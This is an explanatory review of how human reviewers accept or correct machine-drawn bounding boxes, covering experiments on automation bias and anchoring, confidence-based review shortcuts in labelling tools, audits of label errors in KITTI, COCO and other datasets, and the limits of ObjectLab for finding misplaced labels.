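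The last of these has a weakness, because corrections to blue boxes could become rarer either if the detector improved or if people stopped looking. To tell the two apart, managers could mix in some blue boxes with known errors and count how many of those errors reviewers correct. Regular checks of randomly chosen blue boxes would also help, if the reviewer does not see the colour. The repository also includes an untested version of the interface that dims low-uncertainty boxes, which would probably make people even less likely to check them.

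Experiments with mammograms suggest two further measures. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that a strong warning about faulty cues made people rely on them less, but did not reduce the number of missed growths when growths were rare. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed fewer growths overall when they searched the image before seeing the cues. When the cues were correct, however, searching first raised the share of growths missed from 6% to 11%. Reviewers of boxes could make their corrections before seeing the colours, but the second look would take up some or all of the time that the colours save.

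## Experiments on accepting machine suggestions in other labelling tasks

The KITTI trial did not establish why people leave badly placed boxes uncorrected. Experiments with numbers, text, video and medical scans offer some clues, because they varied conditions that the trial kept the same for everyone, such as how much work a correction takes.

Some reviewers accept a faulty box because they see the error and consider it harmless. There are four other likely explanations. Reviewers may trust the machine and check its boxes less. The proposed edge may anchor their own estimate. They may press "accept" to avoid the effort of dragging edges. Or they may look at the box and miss the error.

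### The effort of making a correction

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 crowd workers check greenhouse gas figures. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, along with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table. The researchers had written these values themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. The first three values were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. The results included only the remaining seven, four of which were wrong.

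The researchers also randomly varied how much work a correction took. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter the value made fewer corrections and missed more errors. But they rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). In a regression that adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics, accuracy did not differ between the groups.

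The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to reject suggestions, whether right or wrong. Beck and colleagues attribute this to effort, but describe the tendency as weak. Some workers may instead have suspected an error but accepted the suggestion because they couldn't find the right value. A reviewer might do the same when a parked van hides the end of a car.

Reviewing boxes usually resembles the more demanding version of this task, because people reject a misplaced box by fixing it. The difference in effort may be even larger, since accepting a box can take one key press, while fixing an oversized one requires moving all four edges. The effect is probably in the same direction for boxes, but its size is unknown.

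Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them. In an object detection task, one person could flag misplaced boxes with a single key and another could move the edges. Judging by their results, the first person would flag more of the misplaced boxes, but also more of the good ones.

People also choose between correcting a suggestion and starting again. *FocalClick* (2022), which describes a tool for outlining objects, reports that users wanted to discard a proposed outline if its IoU was below 0.75. A box is quicker to redraw than an outline, so reviewers might discard boxes with an even higher IoU if their software makes redrawing easy.

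### Attitudes, first impressions and pay

A week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the workers answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors. Sceptical workers rejected more correct values, but caught enough additional errors to be more accurate overall.

This is some evidence that trust matters, but nobody can assign attitudes at random, and sceptical people may simply be more careful. More than half of the suggestions were also wrong, which favoured the sceptics. Suppose sceptics miss 30% of errors and reject 30% of correct suggestions, while enthusiasts miss 40% and reject 25%. With four wrong suggestions out of seven, sceptics are right 70% of the time and enthusiasts 66%. If only one box in ten is wrong, sceptics are still right 70% of the time, but enthusiasts reach 73.5%. Sceptical reviewers would still let fewer misplaced boxes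 through, but they would alter more good ones.

Workers who first saw three wrong suggestions were no better at catching later errors than those who first saw three right ones. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers did not help either, perhaps because they were already doing their best or thought they were unlikely to win it.

Ten tables may be too few for trust to build up, but a longer text-labelling task also showed no sign of growing trust. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 21 students classified the opinions in tweets over two rounds of 100 tweets each. One group accepted 73% of a fixed model's suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second. Another group, whose model learned from each student's answers, accepted 68% and then 69%.

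However, the researchers had excluded a student who accepted almost every suggestion, spending less than a second on each. This may have sensibly protected the dataset, but it removed the clearest case of the behaviour in question. Accuracy is also hard to interpret because 94% to 97% of the suggestions were right on the 60 tweets with expert labels, leaving only about two to four wrong ones to catch. Because the students chose between categories, the result is more relevant to checking a box's class than its position.

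Routine monitoring might reveal growing trust in a model's outlines. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, recommends tracking how closely the model's outlines match the final versions and how long people spend adjusting them. If the match improves and adjustment time falls without any change to the model, automation bias may be the cause. Easier images would produce the same pattern, so a manager would also need to compare similar images over time.

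### Errors that people do not recognise

In the emissions task, people caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

Trust and laziness cannot fully explain such failures. One suggestion was correct, but workers needed specialist knowledge to see why, and only 21% judged it correctly. The others rejected it, although accepting it would have taken less effort. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show whether workers would have made the same mistakes on their own.

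Whether a box is wrong sometimes also depends on the labelling rules. A reviewer may see exactly where a box ends but not know whether it should include a car's wing mirrors or the hidden half of a dog.

### Heavy editing that may still follow the suggestion

Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, asked 18 volunteers to mark and label events in surveillance-style videos. The volunteers had to place the start and end of each event, much as they would place the left and right edges of a box. Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five in which a model had already marked segments.

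The volunteers accepted only 24.2% of the suggested segments unchanged. They moved boundaries in 64.7%, changed labels in 50.1%, and split or merged 56.8%, often making several of these changes to the same segment. They still worked faster with suggestions, taking 146 seconds per video instead of 190.

These volunteers did not accept suggestions passively. But a high editing rate does not show that people catch most errors, because the rate also depends on how many suggestions need editing. The researchers had tested how well their model matched videos to descriptions, but not how accurately it timed events. Its suggestions may have needed far more editing than the Indian traffic boxes, which volunteers rarely adjusted.

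People can also edit a suggestion and remain anchored to it. Suppose three people working from scratch would mark the end of an event at 58, 60 and 62 seconds. A model suggests 56 seconds, and they change this to 57, 58 and 59. They agree more closely than they would have without the suggestion, but their average is 58 seconds instead of 60, which is closer to the model's answer.

Agreement increased with suggestions, and the standard deviation of the end times fell from 2.10 to 1.21. Gutiérrez and colleagues note that this could reflect less random variation or a pull towards the model, and that volunteers who edit a suggestion may still be anchored to it. The volunteers also deleted none of the suggested segments, so they may have reworked the model's segmentation without asking whether each segment belonged there.

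A better test gives people different starting points for the same object. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, using outlines of the treatment area in patients with bladder cancer. Thirteen physicians corrected outlines from different algorithms in separate sessions, without knowing which algorithm had produced each one. The researchers compared 13 short stretches where two algorithms' outlines were more than 5 mm apart.

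In 151 of the 169 comparisons (89%), the stretch that started further from the reference was still further away after correction. If the starting point had made no difference, this would have happened about half the time. The physicians made the bigger adjustment to the worse outline in 119 comparisons, but this was usually not enough to bring it as close to the reference as the other one.

With boxes, the equivalent would be a reviewer who moves an edge from 20 pixels off to 8, but moves the same edge to 3 pixels off when it starts 5 off. The reviewer makes a larger correction to the worse edge but still leaves it less accurate.

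This experiment is the closest parallel to correcting boxes, because the physicians had to move a boundary instead of choosing a label. The effect may be weaker for a car in good light, whose edges are easier to see than the border of a treatment area, but it could be just as strong where another object hides the edge. The experiment also cannot distinguish anchoring from lack of effort, since someone who stops dragging too early leaves the same error as someone whose judgement has shifted towards the suggestion.

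Other medical experiments are less conclusive. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) compared outlines that two oncologists drew by hand with ones they later made by editing an AI's proposals. With editing, the average overlap between the two oncologists' prostate outlines rose from an IoU equivalent of about 0.64 to about 0.80. But the edited outlines of the prostate and rectum were generally no closer to an expert panel's than the hand-drawn ones. So if two reviewers start from the same machine-drawn box, their agreement is weak evidence that the final box is right.

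*Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool* detected no bias from editing. Oncologists judged 96 pairs of outlines, each with one drawn by hand and one edited from a software proposal. They accepted only the edited outline in eight cases and only the hand-drawn one in four (*p* = 0.39). The test was too small to rule out a bias, and a yes-or-no judgement could easily miss a shift of a few millimetres.

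### What happens when people see the machine's confidence

A high class score could discourage people from checking a bounding box. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested how people respond to displayed confidence. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours were equally common, so only the confidence figure could help participants judge the answer.

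The researchers randomly assigned people to AIs whose confidence scores were calibrated differently. The standard AI's typical confidence in a wrong answer was about 27%, and people accepted 48% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials. For an overconfident AI, these figures were 50% and 62%. By the last ten of the 50 trials, people had learned to discount the inflated scores, and acceptance of wrong answers had fallen to 18% with the standard AI and 19% with the overconfident one. When high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants failed to adapt.

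Reviewers of boxes would probably find this harder to learn, because they rarely find out straight away whether a box they accepted was misplaced. Their scores are also less useful. An ideal observer in the experiment could have judged 97% of the answers correctly from the confidence alone, but class scores correlate only moderately with IoU. However, reviewers can check the image, so they may depend less on the score.

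*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) studied 28 clinicians who diagnosed breast ultrasound images with an AI's help. In some rounds, the AI also marked the suspected tumour on the image. When the AI showed confidence below 90%, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when it showed no confidence figure. Confidence of 90% or more did not significantly change their trust or agreement, although the researchers' summary reports a substantial increase in trust.

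If the same is true of boxes, low scores may encourage checking more than high scores discourage it. But the evidence is weak, because the rounds always came in the same order and the images with low confidence were probably harder. The clinicians also judged the diagnosis, not the position of the marked region, so the experiment cannot show whether a high score makes reviewers less likely to notice a misplaced box.

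### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different response to a change in the task:

| Explanation | Test with misplaced boxes | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the machine | Tell one group that a detector drew the boxes and another that a beginner did | People correct fewer boxes when they think a detector drew them |
| Anchoring | Start the same box too far left for one group and too far right for another | The corrected boxes still differ in the same direction |
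| Avoiding effort | Have one group flag misplaced boxes with a key and another fix them | The group that only flags catches more of them |
| Failure to see the error | Magnify the edges for one group | That group catches more errors |

In the anchoring test, participants need to click all four edges from scratch, so that staying close to the starting box saves no work. They also need to know that a computer placed that box at random, so that they have no reason to trust it. If the edges they click are still shifted towards the starting box, anchoring is the best explanation.

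It is also hard to tell whether people accept a machine's suggestion because they trust it or because they are unsure of the right answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a reasoning task in which people answered before seeing an AI's prediction. When the two differed, people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time if they had the lowest confidence in their own, and 35.9% if they had the highest. This analysis covered only 27 people, and the researchers planned it after the experiment. A similar method could still be useful for boxes, with people drawing their own box and rating their confidence before seeing the detector's. If someone is sure of a well-placed edge but moves it to match a worse one, uncertainty probably isn't the reason.

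One experiment combining the last two tests in the table could show whether reviewers fail to see the errors or see them but avoid the effort of fixing them. Suppose each group reviews the same 100 misplaced boxes. If people flag 50 and fix 45 at normal size, but flag 80 and fix 75 with magnified edges, most of the problem is that they don't see the errors. If they flag 80 and fix only 45 at either size, they see most of the errors but avoid correcting them.

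## Observed datasets and review queues: where misplaced boxes survive

In all the experiments described so far, a person looked at the machine's suggestion. In large labelling projects, software often selects which boxes people see, and several commercial tools can make that selection by confidence score. A misplaced box with a high score can therefore enter a dataset without anyone seeing it, and tools that later search for bad labels may also miss it.

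### Scores on the screen and boxes that skip review

Several labelling tools show scores to reviewers. Geti, a program for labelling images and training detectors, shows a percentage beside the name of each predicted object, according to Intel's *Annotation Editor*. V7's *Use trained models with Auto-Annotate* describes a tool that scores every machine-drawn box and lets the user set a minimum score. Robovision's *View confidence score for predictions* warns that a high score does not necessarily mean a prediction is correct.

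Companies give different advice about using confidence scores. Intel tells users not to worry about low scores if the location and label look right, which at least directs their attention to the box. Labellerr's *Magic Wand Confidence Filtering* promotes a slider that helps teams accept high-confidence predictions quickly and review uncertain ones carefully. A team that works this way will spend less time on a misplaced box scored 0.95 than on a well-placed one scored 0.55.

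Some tools let boxes skip individual review. Clarifai offers a button that accepts all suggestions at the chosen score threshold. Another Clarifai workflow automatically saves boxes above a cut-off as finished annotations. It can record them under a person's user name, so an auditor could later mistake a machine-drawn box that nobody had seen for human work. Clarifai suggests sending the less confident predictions to a person.

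Documentation shows what these tools allow, but not how many teams use the shortcuts. The most detailed account of a cut-off comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS's *Automate data labeling* describes Ground Truth, a service that still runs but no longer accepts new customers. It works as follows:

1. People label a random sample of the images.
2. Software trains a detector on part of this sample and tests it on the rest.
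3. It compares the detector's boxes with the human ones and chooses a score cut-off that should give a mean IoU of 0.6.
4. It runs the detector on the unlabelled images and keeps the boxes for images that reach the cut-off, without sending them to a worker.
5. People label some of the low-scoring images, the software retrains the detector, and the cycle repeats.

This is better than an arbitrary cut-off of 0.9, because the threshold depends on how well the boxes fit. But the target is low, and users cannot change it. A box shifted sideways by a quarter of its width has an IoU of 0.6. The mean also includes missed objects. If these count as 0, four boxes with an IoU of 0.75 and one missed object meet the target, as do five boxes with an IoU of 0.6.

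AWS's *Annotate data for less with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* demonstrates the service on 1,000 photographs of birds. The software labelled 392 of them without human help, which cut the cost by 27%. The mean IoU of these labels was just above 0.6, as intended. Each image's score was the average of its boxes' scores, so an image could pass the cut-off even if one of its boxes had a low score. For example, four boxes with scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.65 average 0.89, so with a cut-off of 0.85, nobody would check any of them. AWS notes that some uses may need additional human review.

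### How many errors a cut-off can hide

Suppose a detector draws 10,000 boxes with the right class, and the 7,000 that score at least 0.9 skip review. If 15% of those have an IoU between 0.5 and 0.75 and need correction, 1,050 misplaced boxes enter the dataset without human review.

Suppose also that 900 (30%) of the other 3,000 boxes are misplaced, and reviewers correct 60% of these. The 360 they leave uncorrected bring the total in the finished dataset to 1,410 misplaced boxes. About three quarters of these, 1,050, never reached a reviewer, so even perfect reviewers could not have corrected them.

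The score is still informative in this example, because low-scoring boxes are misplaced twice as often as high-scoring ones. But there are so many high-scoring boxes that they account for more of the errors despite their lower error rate. Checking 200 of the 7,000 boxes at random would reveal this. It would find about 30 misplaced boxes and estimate the error rate to within about 5 percentage points. Because annotators tend to accept loose boxes, the checkers should draw their own boxes before they see the detector's.

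Other review queues prioritise images where a detector's output and the existing labels disagree. In an example from Voxel51's *CVAT Integration*, annotators start with the images that have the most high-scoring detections without a matching label. Here a high score moves an unmatched box towards the front of the queue instead of exempting it from review.

Matching again depends on IoU, and Labelbox users choose the IoU above which a prediction matches a label. At a threshold of 0.5, a loose label whose IoU with the detector's well-placed box is 0.6 counts as a match and stays out of a queue of mismatches. A threshold of 0.8 would put that label in the queue, along with many good labels for which the detector's box is misplaced.

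### Misplaced and missing labels in public datasets

Audits that relabel public benchmarks show which errors remain in published data. People produced most of the original labels in these benchmarks, so the audits do not measure how many misplaced machine-drawn boxes pass review.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had people relabel the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Several annotators searched each image for people and drew boxes around them. Others then judged whether each box contained a real person who was standing or walking, and their answers gave the probability that the box contained a pedestrian.

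The number of errors depends heavily on which pedestrians are included:

| Pedestrians included | Missing: no overlap with any original label | Counted as misplaced: best IoU above 0 but below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All, probability at least 0.5 | 683 | 179 |
| At least 25 pixels high, outside "don't care" areas, probability at least 0.5 | 228 | 156 |
| At least 25 pixels high, outside "don't care" areas, probability at least 0.8 | 97 | 109 |
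| At least 40 pixels high, outside "don't care" areas, probability at least 0.8 | 42 | 87 |

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. This corresponds to the 206 errors among pedestrians at least 25 pixels high with a probability of at least 0.8, divided by those errors plus the 896 original labels. The same calculation for pedestrians at least 40 pixels high gives about 13%. Most missing pedestrians were small or ambiguous, but many of the badly fitting labels were for people who were easy to see.

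Penquitt and colleagues, from the same group, found a similar pattern in 2026 when they relabelled images from four benchmarks. They counted an object as missing if its new box had an IoU of at most 0.1 with every original label, and as misplaced if the highest IoU was between 0.1 and 0.5. "Clear" objects in the table are at least 40 pixels high and have a class probability of at least 0.8.

| Dataset | All objects: missing | All objects: misplaced | Clear objects: missing | Clear objects: misplaced |
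|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 16,219 | 7,736 | 2,685 | 3,497 |
| KITTI | 22,710 | 7,167 | 961 | 2,174 |
| PASCAL VOC | 3,654 | 2,210 | 761 | 1,290 |
| Cityscapes | 5,249 | 2,385 | 2,229 | 1,318 |

Among clear objects, misplaced labels seem to outnumber missing ones in three of the four datasets. Wrong classes were much rarer, with 98 among the clear objects in COCO.

However, some of the boxes counted as misplaced were probably for objects that had no label. If an unlabelled person stands partly behind a labelled one, the new box for the unlabelled person may have an IoU of 0.3 with the neighbour's label and so count as misplaced.

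The Cityscapes training images give an idea of how often this happens. There, annotators kept the original boxes and only added objects that had none. Even so, 747 of the 2,493 clear objects without a match (30%) counted as misplaced, presumably because they overlapped a labelled neighbour. If the same share of missing objects fell into the wrong category elsewhere, the corrected figures would be roughly as follows:

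| Dataset | Clear objects: missing | Clear objects: misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 3,800 | 2,300 |
| KITTI | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| PASCAL VOC | 1,100 | 1,000 |

Misplaced labels would then clearly outnumber missing ones only in KITTI. The correction is rough because objects overlap more in some datasets than in others, but it shows that which error is more common depends on how the audit separates them.

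### Disagreement between annotators

Both audits count a label as misplaced only if its IoU is below 0.5. They therefore treat labels with an IoU of 0.6 to 0.8 as correct, although many high-scoring misplaced boxes fall in this range.

A stricter limit would be hard to defend with only one new box per object, because careful annotators also disagree. In *ChildGaze* (Penchala, Kontham and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently boxed faces and hands in 1,187 video frames, and their boxes had a mean IoU of 0.808. That is equivalent to a sideways shift of about 11% of a box's width, compared with 7% for the hand-drawn boxes in Open Images. An IoU of 0.8 between a label and a new box may therefore reflect an error in the label or ordinary disagreement between annotators.

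Several new boxes per object would help tell these cases apart. If three people place the right edge of a car at 98, 100 and 103 pixels, a label that ends at 88 is probably wrong. If they place the edge at 85, 100 and 110 because a van hides the end of the car, the same label is within the range of reasonable answers. In their 2026 audit, Penquitt and colleagues collected at least 11 opinions on the class of each object but kept only one box. They explain that independent boxes from several people would have exceeded their budget, which paid for 5,000 hours of annotation.

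### How ObjectLab looks for badly placed labels

Relabelling everything is expensive, so some tools use a detector to suggest which labels to check. Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller (2023), in *ObjectLab*, score each label by comparing it with the most similar overlapping box that the detector gave the same class. They ignore detections with scores of 0.5 or less. The similarity is

similarity = 0.9 × IoU + 0.1 × exp(−*d*/0.1)

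Here *d* is the distance between the two boxes' corner coordinates, measured as fractions of the image size. IoU mostly determines the result, and the other term mainly prevents ties between boxes that do not overlap.

Suppose an image is 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and a label of 200 by 200 pixels sits 40 pixels to the left of a detected box of the same size. The IoU is 0.67 and *d* is about 0.057, so the similarity is 0.66. Identical boxes get 1. A label also gets 1 if the detector found no overlapping object of that class, so ObjectLab cannot identify a badly placed label on an object the detector missed.

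ObjectLab then combines the scores of all labels in an image, giving lower scores slightly more weight. If the label in the example shares its image with two others that score 0.95, the image scores 0.83. With 19 such labels, the image scores 0.93, so one bad label is easy to overlook in a crowded scene. Finally, the tool combines this result with scores for missing labels and wrong classes.

Tkachenko and colleagues checked the 100 COCO images with the worst ObjectLab scores, based on the stronger of their two detectors, and found label errors of some kind in 71. After looking through images at different points in the ranking, they estimate that about 3% of COCO images contain a badly placed label. That is far below the relabelling result of thousands of misplaced labels in 5,000 images, even after the rough correction. The gap probably reflects both the overlap rule and how obvious an error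 had to be for someone judging by eye to count it.

ObjectLab did less well in the 2026 benchmark of real label errors. Penquitt and colleagues compared it with a simple rule: take the detector's boxes that match no label, and check the highest-scoring ones first. They report each method at the cut-off that gave the best balance between errors found and false alarms:

| Dataset and method | Share of label errors found | Share of flagged boxes that were real errors |
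|---|---|---|
| COCO, ranking by score | 51% | 38% |
| COCO, ObjectLab | 28% | 35% |
| KITTI, ranking by score | 62% | 57% |
| KITTI, ObjectLab | 34% | 41% |

The researchers adapted ObjectLab by multiplying each detection's score by a measure of how suspicious the whole image was, so the benchmark did not test ObjectLab's score for individual labels. They also considered only detections whose IoU with every label of the same class was below 0.5, so the benchmark does not show how well either method finds smaller placement errors. It does not give separate results for missing and misplaced labels either.

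The detector limits what any such tool can find. In the 2025 pedestrian study, Penquitt and colleagues report that up to 66% of errors remained undetected when they included pedestrians of any size. With a minimum height of 25 pixels, YOLOX detected 186 of 330 errors and Cascade R-CNN detected 260, so they missed 44% and 21%. These counts are the maximum for each detector and require checking even its low-scoring boxes.

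An error counted as found if the detector's box had an IoU of 0.1 with the new reference box. Reviewers then judged whether the detector's box contained a pedestrian, not whether it fitted the pedestrian well. The procedure could therefore replace a misplaced label with another misplaced box.

### When the label and the detector share an error

ObjectLab relies on disagreement between a label and a detector's prediction, which may be absent if the label came from a similar detector. Suppose a detector draws a box around the rear half of a cargo bike, and the box skips review because of its high score. A new detector trained on similar images makes the same mistake. ObjectLab then compares two nearly identical boxes and gives the label a score close to 1.

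Tkachenko and colleagues guard against a simpler version of this problem by splitting the dataset into five parts and checking each with a detector trained on the other four, so the detector can't memorise the labels it is checking. But it can still learn labelling errors that recur in the other parts. If most cargo bikes in the dataset have labels that cover only the rear half, the detector will draw half-boxes on new images too. Tkachenko and colleagues saw signs of this. When their detectors found an object, the box usually fitted well, except in classes whose original labels were also badly placed.

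Random mistakes are easier to find. If an annotator's hand slips and one label ends up 30 pixels too far left, a detector trained on thousands of other labels is unlikely to repeat the error.

In the earlier example, 1,050 misplaced boxes entered the dataset unseen. If a new detector repeats 800 of these errors and places the other 250 boxes correctly, ObjectLab can identify at most those 250. It may also flag correct labels. A correct label around a whole cargo bike has an IoU of about 0.5 with a detector box that covers only half the bike, so the label gets a low score, and a careless reviewer might shrink it to match the detector's box.

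Reviewers can add to the false agreement. Penquitt and colleagues tested class names, but not box placement, by asking annotators to name objects with and without a suggested class. For kitchen objects in COCO, the average probability of the suggested class was 16.8 percentage points higher when annotators saw the suggestion. They found no such increase for KITTI.

No one appears to have measured how often shared errors hide misplaced boxes from ObjectLab. Researchers could do this by taking labels that people had accepted from a detector and asking others to draw boxes around the same objects without seeing those labels. They could then check how many of the misplaced labels ObjectLab had flagged. This requires a record of which boxes a machine drew, and a team loses that record if its software saves those boxes under a person's name.

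### Test scores that reward the same mistakes

Misplaced test labels penalise detectors for correct boxes, and enough of them can rank a worse detector above a better one. Suppose 30 of the 100 labels in a test set are half-boxes that reviewers accepted from an old detector. A new detector that predicts the same half-boxes and places the other 70 boxes correctly passes on all 100 objects at an IoU threshold of 0.75. A better detector that boxes every object correctly passes on only 70, and a stricter threshold does not help.

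KITTI shows how much a detector can gain from training on labels like those in the test, although KITTI's labels did not come from a detector. Penquitt and colleagues graded several detectors on both the original and the new labels. The detectors included RT-DETR-L, a detection transformer trained on the original KITTI labels, and Grounding DINO, which had not trained on either set.

| Detector | Test labels | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.75 |
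|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | Original | 96.2 | 87.8 |
| RT-DETR-L | New | 50.2 | 26.8 |
| Grounding DINO | Original | 51.3 | 29.5 |
| Grounding DINO | New | 57.3 | 44.8 |

RT-DETR-L was far ahead of Grounding DINO on the original labels but behind it on the new ones. This is partly because RT-DETR-L had learned to ignore many distant objects that the original labels left out and the new ones include. But on large objects, which the original labels rarely missed, its AP also fell from 80.2 to 44.4, while Grounding DINO's rose from 36.2 to 67.5.

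Grounding DINO's gain was also larger at 0.75 than at 0.5, which suggests that its boxes fitted the new labels more closely than the old ones. Changes in class labels may have contributed too. In the validation images, the number of people labelled as sitting rose from 40 to 229, and AP gives this class as much weight as cars.

KITTI is an extreme case. On COCO, the new labels lowered the AP of six detectors by 0.1 to 5.2 points and hardly changed their ranking.

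### What misplaced boxes cost in training

Random errors in training labels partly cancel out, but consistent ones do not. If every labelled box is 10 pixels too far right, the detector learns the shift.

For boxes 100 pixels wide, a 10-pixel sideways shift gives an IoU of 90/110, or 0.82. A detector with this shift but no other errors would have an AP of 100 at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, but 0 at 0.85 and above. Its AP averaged over COCO's ten thresholds would be 70. A test at 0.5 would therefore show no harm from the bad labels.

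This may be why training on accepted boxes did almost no measurable harm in Open Images, where the scoring method traditionally uses a threshold of 0.5. The same comparison at 0.9 would be a better test.

Penquitt and colleagues trained three detectors on the original labels and again on the new ones. The table gives the range of changes in AP, in points, when they switched to the new training labels:

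| Dataset | Change when tested on original labels | Change when tested on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | −0.5 to +0.7 | +0.4 to +1.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | −2.7 to +0.1 | +0.3 to +1.8 |
| KITTI | −44.0 to −36.3 | +27.5 to +34.1 |

Outside KITTI, the changes were small. Detectors mostly did better when the training and test labels came from the same set, and Penquitt and colleagues point out that an independent judgement would need a third set of labels or another task. The new labels added missing objects as well as changing boxes, and the results are averages over all IoU thresholds, so they can't show how much the misplaced boxes alone reduced performance, or whether the effect was greater at strict thresholds.

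In *Smooth bounding box for object detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) make training more tolerant of errors in the labels. They compare each predicted box with the labelled box and with slightly larger and smaller copies of it, then use the highest IoU to calculate the loss. They report better accuracy for several detectors, including YOLOv11n. This suggests that small errors in box edges do some harm, although a more tolerant loss might also help for other reasons.

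The method does not identify the correct edge. Suppose an object measures 100 by 100 pixels, its label measures 104 by 104, and the tolerance is 4 pixels. If all the boxes share their top-left corner, predicted boxes of 100 by 100 and 108 by 108 both incur no penalty. Zhou and colleagues also assume that errors depend on the annotator, for example through fatigue, and not on the image. This assumption fits machine-drawn boxes poorly, because a detector that cuts cargo bikes in half makes its errors on particular kinds of objects. A small tolerance around each label would not recover the missing half.
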